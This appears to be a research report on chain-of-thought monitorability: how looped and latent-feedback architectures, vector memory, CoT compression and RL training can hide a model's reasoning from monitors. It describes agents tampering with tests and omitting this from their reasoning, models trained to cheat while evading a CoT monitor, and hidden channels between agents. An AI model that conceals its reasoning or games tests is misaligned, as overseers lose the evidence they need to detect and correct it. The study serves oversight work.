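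Layers are a poor unit for exact comparison because engineers disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count elementary operations on pairs of numbers. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. They define a function's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which could compute any function in very few steps. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so they calculate an upper bound from a known circuit.

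For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bounds on depth run from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Text length has little effect, with the maximum length contributing 340 of the largest model's 11,662 steps. The team also wrote software that estimates depth in seconds and overshoots the manual figures by about 28%. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses a few of them for each token. A developer can apparently add much capacity through experts without lengthening the chain of hidden steps.

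Opaque serial depth depends on which steps count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone, and whether training pushed the step towards human language. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of untrusted AI systems, proposes a firmer rule in *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*. It counts tokens as interpretable if the model learned them from human material and the developer has not repurposed them to carry other data. This rule excludes blends of several tokens and new symbols that a model invents for its own reasoning.

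Under Redwood's rule, a CoT that drifts into gibberish during reinforcement learning (RL) still counts as text, so the measure doesn't assess whether a particular model's reasoning is legible or honest. But a developer can compute it from the plans before spending money on training, when changing the design is cheapest.

Redwood calculates the depth of a standard transformer as the number of layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17), where width is the number of values in the hidden state and the brackets mean rounding up. A 100-layer network with a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. This figure is not comparable with Gemma's, because Redwood and Google DeepMind use different counting rules. Redwood found no open-source CoT model with a depth above 17,000, and no significant growth in the depth of open models over recent years.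 Developers have been adding written reasoning instead. One exception is Kimi-K3, whose layers carry a running state along the text. Redwood finds its extra depth somewhat concerning, though far less than hidden-state feedback would add.

### What looping saves

A looped model stores fewer weights for the same number of layer steps. Running a 12-layer network twice gives 24 layer steps from 12 layers of parameters. But *SMELT* notes that it also needs roughly as much computation per token as a 24-layer network, and as large a cache. Reports that a looped model rivals one several times its size often count only the stored parameters. Huginn and Ouro (a family of looped models with up to 2.6 billion parameters) both matched or beat much larger models on reasoning tests, but in both comparisons the computation grew with the number of loops while the stored parameters stayed fixed.

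*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) instead trained looped and ordinary models with equal computation, and found that the looped ones predicted text less well and that the gap grew with the number of loops. According to its fitted formula, as reported in *SMELT*, running a block r times is equivalent to having r^0.46 distinct blocks. Two runs are equivalent to about 1.4 blocks and four to about 1.9, although they take as much computation as two and four blocks. The test put looping at a disadvantage, however, because a looped model has fewer parameters in which to store knowledge than an ordinary model of equal depth and computation.

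*SMELT* removed that disadvantage by using mixture-of-experts models, whose parameters can grow without adding much computation. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes experts and looping as complementary ways to improve quality, since looping adds computation without adding parameters.

In one *SMELT* pair, the ordinary model had 12 layers with a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped version ran its middle six layers twice, for 18 layer steps. To offset the extra steps, the team cut the width to 1,056, then raised the number of experts to 288 to restore the lost parameters. Computation per token was nearly equal, at 1.33 and 1.37 billion operations. The team also adjusted the attention layers to keep the cache about the same size.

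With all three budgets closely matched, the looped models did better at every scale tested, up to 54 billion parameters. They reached the same prediction quality with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation. A developer that avoided looping would therefore need about 7% to 22% more computation to match that quality, which is one of the few direct estimates of an architectural monitorability tax. The recipe's designers produced this estimate using their own training data and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

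In the same experiments, two loops worked better than three or four. A separate team, whose work *SMELT* cites, also found two best when training models of 6 and 20 billion parameters. The recipe in the example increased the number of layer steps by 50%. On this evidence, a developer could get most of the computational savings from looping with a modest increase in opaque depth.

Looping may improve unwritten reasoning more than its effect on overall quality suggests. *SMELT* describes earlier experiments by Saunshi and colleagues in which looped models predicted text worse than ordinary models with equal computation, but improved disproportionately on reasoning tasks. In *SMELT*'s own models, looping helped most on code. Someone monitoring a coding agent could therefore see a small gain in average performance and miss a larger gain in what the agent can do between tokens.

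### What latent feedback saves

Wang and colleagues tested hidden-state feedback on 1-billion-parameter models trained on up to 400 billion tokens. Their models matched or approached ordinary transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. When the model read the prompt two or three times before answering, it matched baselines trained on twice as much text on prediction and multiple-choice questions. On some mathematics and coding tasks, it approached baselines trained on up to five times as much text.

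At inference, feeding the hidden state back adds less than 1% to the work of a pass through the network. The model has already computed the hidden state, so combining it with the next token takes only two matrix multiplications. The memory layout and most of the serving software stay the same.

Feedback makes the model harder to train. An ordinary transformer can process every position in a training text at once, because each position needs only the tokens before it, which are already known. With feedback, each position also needs the previous position's hidden state, and computing these one by one would be far too slow. The researchers instead ran several passes over the whole text, each using the hidden states from the previous pass, shifted one position to the right.

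They limited the extra computation by introducing the additional passes late in training. In one run on 200 billion tokens, 75% of batches had a single pass, 22% had two and 3% had three, an average of 1.28. If the main runs followed a similar mix, they matched the result of training on 1.5 times as much text but used about 1.28 times the computation per token, which reduces the net saving to about 15%.

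A model trained only on one and two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. When 3% of the batches used three passes, the model stayed stable through 1,000 feedback passes. Wang and colleagues designed the schedule by trial and error and say it is unclear why it works, so a company scaling it up a thousandfold would be taking a considerable risk.

The researchers also found that the model often wrote shorter reasoning, which they had expected because it could hold intermediate results in its hidden state. They present this as more efficient. A shorter CoT lowers the cost of every answer, so a company could adopt the design for that reason alone and lose part of its monitoring evidence as a side effect.

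### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A few days before GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Fortune (2026) wrote that the method could make models considerably more efficient but left part of the CoT outside natural language, where people would struggle to monitor it. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* contrasted Astra's "recurrent depth reasoning" with the conventional CoT of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as though recurrent depth had replaced CoT.

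Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of his colleagues criticised the report. In a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki called the reporting confused and said that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI did not publish the number), Astra would take at most 200 layer steps per token. That would make it similar to the second row of the table and far below the 100,000 steps in the last row.

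That is reassuring if "computation graph" covers every path that avoids text, but the statement doesn't define the term. If it means a single pass through the network, the statement could be true of a model that carries hidden states from one token to the next, as Wang and colleagues' design does. The statement alone doesn't rule out that Astra works this way, though nothing public indicates that it does.

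The comparison with GPT-4 also allows a wide range. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had double, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, so Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol without contradicting Pachocki. The depth of a looped model can also change after training. Huginn, for example, is designed to let users raise the number of loops at inference. We therefore can't infer from a promise about Astra's present depth how many loops OpenAI trained it to use, or how many it will allow next year.

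In the week after the release, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, questioned the link between loops and hidden reasoning (*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, 2026). He argued that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible CoT, since it only adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. At most, a model that does more per token may need fewer tokens. He added that a larger model would show the same effect, and gave the step from GPT-5.6 Luna to the bigger Sol as an example.

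Raschka's comparison holds for monitoring. A model that runs twice through 100 layers takes no more hidden steps between written tokens than one that runs once through 200 separate layers, and few people would have raised an alarm if OpenAI had simply built a deeper network. The loop may even add less capability, because the second run reuses the same weights, while new layers can learn something different. Extra loops also use computation that could have gone to more written reasoning, so a company with a fixed computing budget has a reason to stop at a few. Additional depth of either kind could still make a model harder to monitor, so the number of hidden steps deserves more attention than whether a loop produced them.

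OpenAI's disclosures disprove the strongest version of the press account, because Astra still writes a CoT. It writes less than Sol, which fits Raschka's mechanism, but a larger network, better initial training or RL could equally explain this. The efficiency claim also needs qualifying. Loops increase the computation for each token, so they save computation on an answer only if the model writes enough fewer tokens, or if the alternative is a network that needs more computation.

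OpenAI accepts that monitoring has become harder. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes the system card as saying that OpenAI takes the decrease "very seriously", but accuses the company of playing down its size. The cause is unclear. OpenAI said it was quite confident that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its CoT. Architecture could still explain the sharp rise in what Astra can do without a CoT, since additional depth would be expected to help there.

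OpenAI's later findings weaken its defence here. The lifecycle study, which covers models from GPT-5 to Astra, found that some architecture changes improved reasoning without a CoT. Inc. Russia's account of the research lists architectural decisions and the wish to cut computing costs among the reasons that models' reasoning has become less transparent. But it also reports that models with more control over their CoT were no better at evading monitors in some separate tests. The published findings don't show how much of Astra's decline is due to loops.

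Redwood Research says the cause is unclear and considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. The evidence is also consistent with OpenAI having merely trained the model better. OpenAI could better distinguish these explanations by training otherwise similar models with different numbers of loops, then comparing how much each writes and what each can solve without writing.

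Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, they had raised concerns that OpenAI might be giving its models a new capacity to conceal their thinking, while an architectural change was letting the models compute for longer before each token. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. They dispute this account. Korbak and Balesni were listed first on the 2025 paper that asked developers to protect readable reasoning. Their concerns show that some people inside the company were worried about the issue, but they don't establish what the new architecture did.

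### Memory stored as vectors

A model can also carry hidden work from one session to the next. Today's agents usually keep their memories as text. After repairing the billing program, the coding agent might save a note that the rounding code is fragile and that one test contains a wrong total. A monitor can read the note, and an engineer can correct or delete it. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn that future systems might store memories as vectors instead, or keep updating their weights between sessions.

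A vector memory could preserve details that a short note leaves out, and save the agent from rereading its notes each time. But it also lets information pass from one session to the next without ever appearing as text. A 100-layer agent that reads its vector memory, works on it further and writes it back could build up a chain of 5,000 hidden layer steps over 50 sessions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the network's number of layers, width and text length don't limit the chain's length, because every rewrite of the memory extends it. The agent might produce readable reasoning in each session while developing a plan in the vector memory.

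Redwood considers this somewhat less worrying than feeding hidden states back at every token, because the feedback happens less often. By contrast, Redwood counts an agent that summarises its own history in words, or exchanges written messages with other agents, as having the same opaque depth as a single pass through its network, however long it runs.

Agents can also share hidden states with each other. For example, one agent might pass part of its cache to another, which then starts with work the first never wrote down. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that this could allow a worrying amount of hidden communication while adding little to serial depth. Serial depth counts consecutive steps, and a lot of information can move in one step. A developer that lets agents share caches therefore has to track what passes between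 them as well as the network's depth.

A team could also store an agent's memory in two forms, as vectors for performance and as a written summary for monitors. The summary would help only as far as it matched the vectors, and nothing would force the two to match unless the agent had to work from the text.

### Whether latent reasoning will take over

For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. The report lists several unresolved disagreements, including whether latent reasoning architectures will become dominant. It appeared in May 2026, so the interviews came before the full-bandwidth transformer and the argument over Astra.

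People who expect reasoning in hidden states to take over can now cite designs that face few practical obstacles. Wang and colleagues' model still produces text, whereas earlier proposals such as COCONUT replaced text with vectors. The model starts from an ordinary, partly trained checkpoint and adds almost no computation per token. *Attention Latent Feedback* followed within about three months, which suggests that others think the idea is worth developing. A company under competitive pressure would find such a design easier to adopt than one that required new hardware or a new kind of training data.

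Yet the published gains come from models of around a billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems. Feeding hidden states back into the model complicates training, and the most successful schedule was found by trial and error. Text also has advantages beyond monitoring. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning for models to learn from, but there is no comparable supply of reasoning in vectors. Engineers also use the chain of thought to find out why a model failed, and would lose that help if the reasoning moved into hidden states.

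Current evidence favours using a small number of loops in looped models, which would keep most hard reasoning in text. Hidden-state feedback has no similar natural limit, because each further step takes little compute and adds another full set of layers to the hidden chain. If its gains persist in large models, a developer that wants text to be the only way information passes from the top layers back to the bottom will have to forgo those gains. Redwood estimates that even some fairly small latent reasoning models would have much greater opaque depth than the largest open-source models that reason in text.

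## Length of reasoning and the price of inference

A developer can lose readable reasoning by training the model to write less, even if the architecture stays the same. Every token in a chain of thought (CoT) costs money and makes the user wait, so companies have a reason to shorten it.

### What a reasoning token costs

To produce one token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore performs about 200 billion operations per token, or 400 trillion for a CoT of 2,000 tokens. A model a quarter of that size could write 8,000 tokens with the same computation.

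Attention adds to the cost of inference. For each new token, the model reads the cached activations of all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a CoT doubles most of the work but roughly quadruples the work of attention. The cache also takes up memory, so a chip that holds longer caches can serve fewer users at once.

A model can process a whole prompt in parallel, but it has to write its reasoning one token at a time. At 50 tokens a second, a CoT of 2,000 tokens delays the answer by 40 seconds. Larger models usually write more slowly on the same hardware. Partly for these reasons, companies charge more for output than for input, and they generally bill the CoT as output even if the customer never sees it.

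Fortune reported in September 2026 that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. Looped models and shorter reasoning are both attempts to reduce that cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

### Repetition and evidence

Suppose the coding agent from the billing example writes 3,000 tokens before it edits the test file. It adds up the same invoice four times, getting the same total each time, and notes in one sentence that changing the expected figure would be quicker than fixing the rounding code. Cutting three of the four additions would save hundreds of tokens, and a monitor would lose almost no useful information. But it would lose the best evidence of misconduct if the sentence about the shortcut were cut, which would save perhaps 20 tokens.

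A simple length penalty treats these cuts the same. It depends only on the token count and the final result, and the altered test passes with or without the incriminating sentence.

According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the problem arises because training shapes the CoT to help the model produce a high-scoring answer, while a monitor uses it to predict something else about that answer, such as whether the model cheated. Compressing the CoT can therefore remove information that the monitor needs but the model doesn't.

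To measure the loss, the team trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty that took correctness into account. An AI judge scored the CoTs for legibility and coverage on Google DeepMind's 0-to-4 scale. On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. On a broader exam, it fell only from 3.96 to 3.87. Further training recovered part of the loss while keeping most of the reduction in length. These declines are modest, and the scores rate the text without measuring how well a monitor performs.

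### What happens when developers compress the CoT

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested monitors directly. They trained three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They used three reinforcement learning (RL) methods that put pressure on length in different ways:

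- ThinkPrune cuts off each attempt at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens and gives credit only for a correct answer before the cut. An attempt that is already short gains nothing by getting shorter.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt. The model earns 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty that grows with its distance from the target in either direction.
- The group length penalty (GLP) compares attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their length scores are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer never earns a bonus for being short.

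For Qwen3-4B, the results on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems were:

| Training | Accuracy | Average CoT in tokens | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 5,497 | – |
| ThinkPrune | 93% | 1,061 | 81% |
| GLP | 90% | 893 | 84% |
| L1, target 3,000 | 87% | 2,474 | 55% |
| L1, target 1,000 | 75% | 752 | 86% |
| L1, target 512 | 69% | 436 | 92% |

ThinkPrune and GLP removed more than four-fifths of the text without reducing accuracy, so most of it was evidently unnecessary for these problems. L1 with a target of 1,000 tokens wrote only slightly less than GLP but scored 15 points lower, possibly because it uses the same target length for easy and hard problems.

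The researchers then ran two intervention tests, in which a monitor that saw only the CoT had to detect planted influences. In one, the model received information about a user's opinions and could bend its advice to suit them. Monitoring held up well in this test. Although some CoTs were 70% shorter, no compressed model scored more than 0.08 below its original on g-mean², which rewards catching real cases without flagging harmless ones. Even the shortest CoTs opened by summarising the user's profile and related the answer to their views, which takes only a sentence or two.

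The other test added a misleading sentence to medical exam questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Most compressed models lost 0.1 or less, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lost more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The heavily compressed models obscured the misleading sentence's influence in different ways. Among responses that gave the planted answer, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the sentence in 40%, up from 6% before compression. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but treated it as confirmation of a diagnosis supposedly reached on clinical grounds. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%.

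How far training had shortened the CoT mattered more than its final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer CoTs than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A company therefore has to compare each compressed model with the original, rather than set one safe minimum length for all its models.

The 512-token target also lowered the three models' accuracy in mathematics by 20 to 24 percentage points, so a company would probably have rejected those versions anyway. The milder settings cut a great deal of text and usually did little harm to monitoring, which is the best evidence that developers can remove much of the repetition without much loss.

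Compression can do other damage even when accuracy remains good. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it frequently made models less safe, more prone to hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) or less reliable across languages. Lewis-Lim's team saw a related problem in Olmo3-7B. A misleading claim about the most common diagnosis raised the chance of the planted answer by 25 percentage points before compression and by 39 points after GLP.

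Compression also tended to make the CoT a worse guide to how a model would answer similar questions. When predicting diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for the diabetic group, about half for the prediabetic group and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its CoT still gave much the same explanation, emphasising glucose, but the model no longer followed it consistently. A monitor could not correct for this by reading the CoT more carefully.

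Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that earlier results on length penalties conflict. MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues predicted a decline and found one in toy tasks. The new results from Lewis-Lim and colleagues don't cover agents. They considered testing models that pursue a hidden objective during a long task, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete the tasks reliably. Their work therefore doesn't test the case that matters most for the billing agent, a strong model with compressed reasoning doing long jobs with tools.

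### Calculating the inference tax

Instead of leaving a large model's CoT uncompressed, a developer can make the swap that *Monitoring Monitorability* describes, to a smaller model that thinks for longer and is easier to monitor but costs more to run. The inference part of the monitorability tax is:

inference tax = (cost of the monitorable option / cost of the cheaper option) − 1

In an invented example, a large model solves a task with 2,000 tokens at $20 per million, which costs $0.04. A smaller model solves it equally well with 12,000 tokens at $5 per million, which costs $0.06. The tax is 0.06 / 0.04 − 1, or 50%. If the smaller model needed only 8,000 tokens, there would be no tax, and below that it would be cheaper than the large model.

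Over ten million tasks, the bill rises from $400,000 to $600,000. The extra $200,000 would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $1 per task, but a company that offers the service for free would find it harder to justify.

The user may also wait longer. If the large model writes 50 tokens a second and the small one 150, the wait is 80 seconds instead of 40. That may matter more than two cents to someone watching a chat window, but it hardly matters for an agent that works overnight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) acknowledges that waiting time may affect such decisions but leaves it out of its comparison.

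OpenAI's list prices make the example more realistic. According to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra launched at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the faster GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. With the same invented token counts, Astra's reasoning costs $0.08 and Sol's costs $0.12. The tax is again 50%, because Astra's output price is also four times Sol's, but the extra cost over ten million tasks doubles to $400,000.

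That calculation leaves out the prompt, which is also cheaper for Sol to read:

| Prompt length in tokens | Astra, 2,000 reasoning tokens | Sol, 12,000 reasoning tokens | Inference tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.08 | $0.12 | 50% |
| 5,000 | $0.12 | $0.13 | 8% |
| 10,000 | $0.16 | $0.14 | −13% |

The two options cost the same when the prompt is about 6,700 tokens long. A coding agent that reads large files could therefore be cheaper to run on the smaller model, even though that model writes six times as much. But agents often reread the same material, and OpenAI charges much less for cached input, at $0.40 per million tokens for Astra and $0.10 for Sol. If the whole prompt is cached, the two options cost the same only at about 133,000 tokens.

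These prices include OpenAI's margin, so its own monitorability tax could be higher or lower than its customers'. The real token counts could also be quite different, and Sol may not match Astra on the hardest tasks however long it reasons.

A customer willing to accept the capabilities of a slightly older model may avoid the tax. Hardwareluxx reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of September's GPT-6 Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. Sol's price per token is also a fifth of Astra's, which suggests that the two used similar numbers of tokens. A developer would still need monitor scores for both models to know whether Sol is easier to monitor.

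Developers can also generate extra reasoning only for runs that need a closer look. OpenAI tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had meaningfully used a hint, and letting the monitor read the new CoT. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned at low effort. Showing the monitor only the follow-up answers helped less, so the benefit came largely from the additional reasoning text.

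In the first invented example, following up on 5% of the large model's runs with another 2,000 tokens each would add an average of $0.002 per task, a tax of 5% instead of 50%, ignoring the cost of rereading the conversation. However, OpenAI calls its results preliminary, and a company would still need a way to choose which runs to follow up on.

### When a short CoT is innocent

A stronger model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes. If the billing agent misreads the rounding code twice, its CoT will contain two false starts and two corrections. A stronger model might understand the code the first time. Its shorter CoT would lack only the errors and corrections, and a monitor might find it easier to follow.

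A comparison of two Google models supports this possibility. DiffusionGemma drafts and refines many tokens together instead of writing them one by one. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that it wrote less reasoning than the corresponding Gemma model in every monitorability test, but that the two were about equally monitorable. The result is incomplete because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one test that required misconduct.

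The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra's shorter CoTs "often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". Astra's high no-CoT capability might explain that, but fewer mistakes wouldn't. OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed it to do so. In the company's wider alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

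To distinguish efficiency from concealment, testers could run an intervention test on tasks the model can solve, with and without the planted influence. In half of the runs of each kind, they would tell the model that a monitor is reading its CoT. In the other half, they would use a notice of the same length to tell it that nobody is reading.

If the model is merely efficient, it should mention the influence whenever the influence changes its answer, whichever notice it receives. Suppose it mentions the influence in 80% of affected runs when it believes it is unobserved. A fall to 40% under the monitoring notice, with the influence still changing its answers just as often, would be strong evidence of concealment. A rate of 40% under both notices would be a problem for monitoring, because the model would be leaving out evidence, but it would not be a sign that the model was hiding anything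 from the monitor.

The test has to track what the model omits as well as how much it writes, because Astra tends to write less when researchers mention a monitor, and it could be cutting either repeated checks or incriminating detail. The test could also miss concealment if the model doesn't believe the notice that nobody is reading.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures on tasks that models need their chain of thought (CoT) to solve, so showing that a model needs its CoT is not an adequate substitute for testing whether monitoring works. The paper's experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips. A developer that shortens its models' reasoning to save money may therefore have to spend some of the savings on checking what the shorter text leaves out.

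## Training: protecting and improving the readable reasoning

A length penalty deliberately puts pressure on the chain of thought (CoT). Reinforcement learning (RL) can also unintentionally make the CoT less useful to a monitor, even if the reward depends only on the answer.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, writing a CoT and an answer each time. A grader, which can be a simple program or another language model, scores each attempt. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score to get the attempt's advantage. It then changes the weights to make every token in above-average attempts more likely and every token in below-average attempts less likely.

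Suppose the billing agent makes eight attempts to repair the invoice program. Three attempts fix the code, two fail, and in the other three the agent changes the expected total in the test file. In two of those three, it writes in its CoT that this is quicker than fixing the code. The table compares a grader that only runs the tests with one that also deducts a point for any mention of tampering in the CoT.

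| Attempts | Score, tests only | Advantage | Score, with the deduction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 genuine repairs | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 altered tests, mentioned in the CoT | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 altered test, not mentioned | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 failures | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the first grader, training reinforces tampering, but it also reinforces writing about it, so a monitor can still find the tampering. With the second, training reinforces silent tampering as much as a genuine repair. The deduction may still make the agent more honest overall if it can fix most bugs, but on bugs it can't fix, only silent tampering earns a point.

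Training against a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor can leave a model's bad behavior in place while making it harder to spot in the CoT, as Anwar and colleagues summarise it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported this effect in March 2025, and the industry's advice against training the CoT to look better largely comes from their work.

For their experiments, Anwar's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to pass the visible tests for programming problems while evading a CoT monitor. At the checkpoint they selected, 86.3% of the model's programs were cheats, which passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheats and 2.9% of the other programs, so a flagged program was, if anything, less likely to be a cheat than an unflagged one. The team chose this checkpoint because it concealed its cheating, so the result shows how bad the problem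 can get but gives little evidence of how often it occurs.

Leaving the CoT unscored means giving up a useful training signal. A monitor that reads the CoT can detect cheating that the tests miss, but the developer can't penalise what it finds. The developer can still use the alerts to find and fix faulty tests, though this takes engineers' time. The developer also can't reward good reasoning steps or discourage text that is rude or hard to follow. If applied strictly, the advice would rule out even length penalties, because they also score the CoT.

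### When graders see the CoT by mistake

A large training run uses many graders, and one wrong setting can expose the CoT to one of them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such errors. The largest exposed about 8% of CoTs to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. Anthropic had already found a smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then.

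OpenAI made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could and couldn't see the CoT, and found no measurable difference. It also found that the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.

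Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence that the exposure did little harm, but describes damage that both checks could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized it only in those. The penalty would then apply in 0.1% of 1.5% of training attempts, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its CoT and its monitorability score stayed the same.

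Such a small share could still matter because the training runs are so large. Even a tiny fraction of a leading company's RL may exceed the amount used in most published research on how quickly monitorability deteriorates, according to Redwood. OpenAI ran experiments to address this, and nearly all of them put more samples under CoT pressure than the training of any model it had released. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the text sounded, changed little. But a model might learn to leave out rare statements about its goals faster than it learns to sound confident.

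Redwood's reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the exposure suppressed statements of this kind. He says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. If the suppression did happen, developers would have lost an earlier warning that the model had such a goal, but he expects that the CoT would still reveal a damaging act in progress.

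Preventing CoT grading takes much less work than investigating whether it caused harm. OpenAI found the exposures by building an automatic detector for CoT grading and running it over past training runs. Engineers have to maintain the detector and update it whenever the training software changes, but scanning a grader's inputs takes little computation compared with producing them. OpenAI repeated the training to check for harm in GPT-5.4 Instant but did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

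### How rewards on the answer reach the CoT

Hiding the CoT from every grader doesn't fully protect it. For each attempt, the weights change in proportion to:

advantage × [∇ log p(CoT) + ∇ log p(answer | CoT)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to a text, and ∇ is the direction of weight change that makes that text more likely. The advantage multiplies both terms, even if the grader read only the answer.

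Suppose the billing company rewards closing messages that reassure the customer. When the agent writes doubts about the rounding code in its CoT, it tends to repeat them in its closing message. The grader then gives the message a lower score, and the training update makes the agent less likely to express doubts in either place. Over many steps, the agent may stop writing down its doubts even though the grader never scored the CoT. It may also carry habits from one text into the other, because the same weights produce both.

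Researchers call this spillover. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites Drori and colleagues (2025) and Hadida and colleagues (2026) among those who found that pressure from monitors can make CoTs less revealing. According to Anwar and colleagues, Hadida's team found that supervising only the output could teach a model to obscure its reasoning, and that the effect carried over to tasks outside its training. Redwood Research thinks spillover may well have affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did.

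A developer can block part of the effect by dropping the first term for some rewards. The score for a reassuring tone would then train only the answer's tokens, while the score for a correct repair would still train the CoT. This requires a modest change to the training code, but the agent would no longer learn to plan its wording in the CoT, so its messages might improve more slowly. The CoT and the answer would also still be produced by the same weights. To separate them completely, the developer would need to train and run two models, one to reason and one to answer.

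### When the reward is wrong

Graders sometimes reward the wrong thing. A faulty test may accept a broken program, for example, or a language model acting as a judge may prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Yan and Hewitt tested whether such misspecified rewards make a CoT less informative even when nobody puts pressure on it. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, with the same prompts. One model in each pair received a reward that matched its instructions, and the other received a reward that contradicted them. There were three tasks:

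- The prompt asked for an answer within a word limit, but the wrong reward gave credit only for exceeding it.
- The prompt asked the model to compare two responses that people had liked equally. The wrong reward favoured whichever came from Gemini over the one from Claude.
- The prompt asked for a program that passed every test. The wrong reward gave credit for passing some tests and failing others.

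The researchers ran each task with two sizes of GPT-OSS and an NVIDIA model. On average, models with the wrong reward violated the instructions in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that saw the instructions and the CoT, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the violations. No combination of model and task scored above 0.34 on g-mean², not far above the 0.25 expected from random guessing.

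On the first task, some answers were three times the word limit, even though the CoT before them was mostly about staying within it. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models reasoning about what is in the prompt, which didn't include the reward, so training changed the models' behavior without giving them a description of the reward to reason about.

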